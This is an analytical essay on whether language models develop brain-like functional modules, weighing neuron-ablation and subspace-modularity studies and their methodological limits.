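Han and colleagues draw two conclusions about why this specialization arises. The first is that it doesn't require pressure to save energy, because nothing in a language model's loss penalizes active neurons. This is well supported, and the same reasoning applies to the other constraints, since the models also had no physical distances, no genetic scaffold and no local learning rule, and they learned mostly from shuffled text. So none of the five constraints is necessary for specialization of this degree, though any of them could contribute to it in brains.

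Their second conclusion is that the need to avoid interference may be enough by itself to produce specialization. Their example is predicting the end of a detective novel, which can require logic, guesses about motives and knowledge of how bullets travel, all at once. Using separate neurons for these computations would keep them from disrupting one another and reduce interference during learning.

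This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the amount of interference, and the overlap figures may support a different explanation. Two random sets, each containing 0.1% of a model's neurons, would overlap by only about 0.05%. The overlap between domains was 60 times as large, partly because the important neurons are concentrated in certain layers. But even if they all came from the same tenth of the model, random sets would overlap by only 0.5%. We would therefore expect low overlap between domains even without pressure to keep them apart, but the high overlap within domains needs an explanation.

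Training might produce this pattern by reusing neurons wherever they help, even if interference played no part. A neuron that helps with addition is useful for many kinds of arithmetic problem but not for judging how someone feels. Both explanations attribute specialization to the tasks and the data, so the choice between them does not affect the first conclusion, but it does matter for predicting what other models will do. To distinguish the explanations, researchers would have to change how much two tasks conflict without changing how much computation the tasks share.

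### What the most important neurons leave out

An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain share about 23% of their top neurons, so most of the top neurons for one arithmetic task are not top neurons for another. The domains look more like families of overlapping circuits than single blocks of neurons that an engineer could remove.

The separation also weakens when the analysis includes more neurons. With the top 5% of neurons for each task, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them. Han and colleagues point out that larger sets overlap more by chance, but random sets of this size would overlap by only about 2.6%. In Qwen2.5-32B, altering the top 5% lowered accuracy by 43 points within a domain and 17 points in other domains, while altering only the top 0.1% lowered it by 18 and 2 points. Specialization is thus strongest in a small group of neurons, while many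 less specialized ones contribute to the same answers.

The ablation method makes the effects look larger than ordinary damage would, because it gives neurons values that favor the wrong answer. Replacing a neuron's activity with its average is more like a lesion. When Han and colleagues did this in Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy in the targeted domain fell by 8.0 points for formal reasoning, 6.2 for language, 1.9 for social reasoning and 1.8 for physical reasoning. Accuracy in other domains fell by about 0.6 points each time. The effects are still specific, but the model mostly works without these neurons. Ngo's module pruning would need to remove a whole ability, which would probably mean removing many more neurons and doing more damage to other abilities.

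### Are the four domains built into the test?

Han and colleagues chose their domains from neuroscience, so their results might reflect how they sorted the tasks. To check this, they had an algorithm divide the tasks into four groups using only the neuron overlaps. These groups matched their domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This is good evidence that the domains fit the models, but the researchers had specified the number of groups and picked tasks typical of each domain. A word problem about friends sharing a bill, for example, would involve both arithmetic and social reasoning, and might not fit any one group.

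Tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words. When the algorithm grouped the tasks by the meaning of their prompts instead, agreement with the domains was at most 0.39. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons after Han and colleagues controlled for prompt similarity, but with the best-performing measure of similarity, the remaining effect was only 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the other three. Similar content may therefore account for much of the pattern.

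As another check, Han and colleagues ran the analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. It could do the language tasks but almost none of the others, so they conclude that the finer divisions depend on the model being able to solve the problems.

That conclusion is reasonable, but GPT-2 is a weak control because it usually gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning question, and attribution patching depends on the difference between them. A better comparison would follow one large model through training and check whether the neurons for each domain separate as the model learns to solve the tasks.

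### Learning from text written by people

Han and colleagues compare their result to the evolution of wings in bats and birds. When the same trait appears in distantly related species, biologists take it as evidence that the trait is a good solution to a shared problem. The strength of that argument depends on the two cases being independent, but language models are not fully independent of brains, because they learn from text that people wrote.

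A text may reflect how human thought is organized, even though it doesn't show which neurons its writer used. People write about arithmetic in textbooks with special notation, and about feelings in novels and letters. A model could learn to process these subjects separately because people write about them separately. Han and colleagues' controls make it unlikely that shared vocabulary explains everything, but they can't remove the influence of human writing from the training data.

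Models trained on text contain information related to particular brain systems. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) used prompts or fine-tuning to specialize models in one of six domains, such as numbers, space or social life. They then used each model's internal activity to predict brain scans of people listening to stories or reading. Models specialized in a domain tended to predict activity in the matching brain regions better than the other models did. This was true in all 18 combinations of base model, method and dataset, and 12 of the results were individually significant. The experiment doesn't show whether the match comes from how human brains organize these subjects or from the subjects themselves.

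The smaller networks partly answer the objection. The recurrent networks from 2019 learned from artificial signals rather than human text, and many of them still developed specialized parts, although neuroscientists had chosen the tasks. A stronger test would be to train a large model on data that people did not produce, such as simulated physics, and see whether it specializes by type of problem.

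The objection weakens the claim that any intelligent system will tend to be modular. It is a weaker reason to doubt that AI models will be modular, because frontier models also learn from human text. If that text carries some of the brain's organization into models, modular brains would be evidence for modular AI even though models lack the biological constraints.

### Would newer models look the same?

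The six models date from July 2024 to March 2025 and are well behind today's frontier models. Among the six, the more capable models were not clearly more specialized, though the contrast with GPT-2 might suggest they would be. Overlap within domains was 3.5 times the overlap between domains in the smallest model, 5.9 times in one of the 32-billion-parameter models and 4.3 times in the largest.

Many newer models also write out long chains of reasoning, whereas Han and colleagues examined only the last token before a short answer. A model that reasons at length could use many more neurons. All six models in the study are also dense, while many large models now use a mixture of experts. Standard experts mostly specialize in surface features, so the neurons for a domain could be scattered across many of them.

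### Modules that single neurons don't reveal

Han and colleagues looked for unit-level modules with a method that would miss subspace modules. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* defines three levels of modularity, the first at the unit level and the other two in subspaces.

- In orthogonal modularity, two functions use separate sets of directions that a rotation of the network's activity can reveal.
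- In linear modularity, the directions don't have to be perpendicular. Any reversible linear transformation can separate them, within a limit on how much it stretches some directions more than others.

Each level includes the one before it. Reordering neurons is a special case of a rotation (apart from possible mirror reflections), and a rotation is a special case of a linear transformation. A network that is modular at the unit level is therefore modular at all three, but a network can be modular at the linear level without being modular at the other two.

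To measure separation, the researchers removed the neurons or directions for one function at a time and recorded how much accuracy fell on both. The dissociation score is

D = max(0, min(s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub>) − max(c<sub>1</sub>, c<sub>2</sub>))

where s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub> are the drops on the intended tasks and c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub> are the drops on the other task each time. Suppose removing part A lowers accuracy by 0.6 on task 1 and 0.1 on task 2, while removing part B lowers it by 0.5 on task 2 and 0.05 on task 1. The score is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. It is positive only if the smaller intended drop exceeds the larger unintended one, so it requires a double dissociation.

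The researchers applied this score to recurrent networks trained on 11 of the tasks from the 2019 study. They compared two tasks that share no computation. One required responding in the direction opposite to a signal, and the other judging which of two signals was stronger.

| Level | Network with softplus | Network with tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

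Both networks were more than 95% accurate on all 11 tasks. The tanh network is not modular when judged by its neurons, but removing the right directions impairs one task and largely spares the other. The activation function seems to have affected whether the modules lined up with neurons more than whether there were modules.

The study's controls make it unlikely that a flexible enough transformation would find modules in every network. For pairs of tasks that share much of their computation, the best score at the linear level was 0.05. In another experiment, networks had to judge either the color or the motion of a stimulus, depending on a cue. The learned transformations scored 0.26, compared with about 0.001 for random transformations with the same amount of stretching and 0.01 for transformations trained on shuffled labels. Neither separate neurons nor rotations worked on these networks,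 so color and motion could be separated only along directions that were not perpendicular.

The same networks also show why finding information in a model is different from finding a module. For both color and motion, a single direction predicted the stimulus well. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, because the networks relied on a larger set of directions. A researcher who measured only what those single directions predict would have misidentified which part of the network performs the task.

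A claim that a model "is not modular" therefore needs to specify a level. If single neurons respond to a mixture of things, the model lacks unit-level modules for those things, but engineers may still be able to remove one function without much damage to another. They would first have to learn the right transformation from examples of each function, and good examples of something like deception are hard to collect.

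The evidence for language models is less complete. The study covered models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and tested whether sentences close together in one subspace shared grammar while those close together in another shared meaning. It did not remove either subspace to see which abilities the model lost. Han and colleagues counted grammar and word meaning as a single domain, so the study's results do not conflict with their findings.

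The study also suggests why brains might have more unit-level modules than artificial networks do. If a function has its own neurons, the parts of the brain that need its output can connect to only those neurons, which saves wiring in a way that doesn't apply to transformers. Varied tasks might therefore lead both brains and artificial networks to separate their functions, while the need to save wiring leads brains to give each function its own neurons and location.

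### Studies with mixed results

Other studies of language models have found less separation. Han and colleagues describe a 2025 study by AlKhamissi, Tuckute and others that adapted a test neuroscientists use to find the brain's language regions. The test identified neurons that language tasks depend on, but gave mixed results for reasoning. Han and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, which found some separation between tasks about the form of language and tasks that use language for other purposes, such as reasoning or recalling facts. That study grouped all the tasks of the second kind together, so it could not show whether different kinds of reasoning are separate.

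The difference in method may explain the mixed results for reasoning. The adapted brain test selects neurons that are more active for one kind of input than another. Attribution patching also requires that a neuron affect the answer, so it leaves out neurons that respond to a subject without helping to solve the problem.

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, reached a more negative conclusion. They pruned three models from the Llama family to estimate which components mattered for which datasets, and linked the datasets to the skills they require. The components formed communities with distinct mixtures of skills. However, the skills did not group by cognitive function, such as memory or social cognition, whereas they tend to in the human brain.

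Bhandari and colleagues also fine-tuned only the components associated with a particular set of skills. This changed the weights more than fine-tuning a random selection of the same size, but it had no clear advantage in accuracy, and fine-tuning all the components worked best. They conclude that skills in these models are spread widely and depend on interactions between components.

This conflicts less with Han and colleagues' results than it first appears. Bhandari and colleagues studied large architectural components, while Han and colleagues found that neurons for different domains are in the same layers. Components that contain neurons for every domain would look unspecialized. The fine-tuning result is also weak evidence about where existing skills are, because a model may be able to learn in many parts of the network, as Adewuyi and colleagues' experiments with random parameters suggest.

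Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, tried to find modules without choosing the functions in advance. They note that in earlier research, the sets of neurons linked to different functions overlapped considerably. Their own algorithm groups neurons and text samples at the same time, so that neurons are highly active on the samples in their own group. It produced groups with recognizable topics in three Qwen2.5 models. But the algorithm assigns every neuron to exactly one group, so its groups cannot overlap. It can show which function a neuron is most involved in, but not whether it also serves others.

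In a more decisive experiment, researchers could remove the best set of neurons for one domain from a large model, then remove the best set of directions instead, and compare the damage to other domains. If removing directions did much less damage to those domains, looking for brain-like groups of neurons would underestimate how modular the model is.
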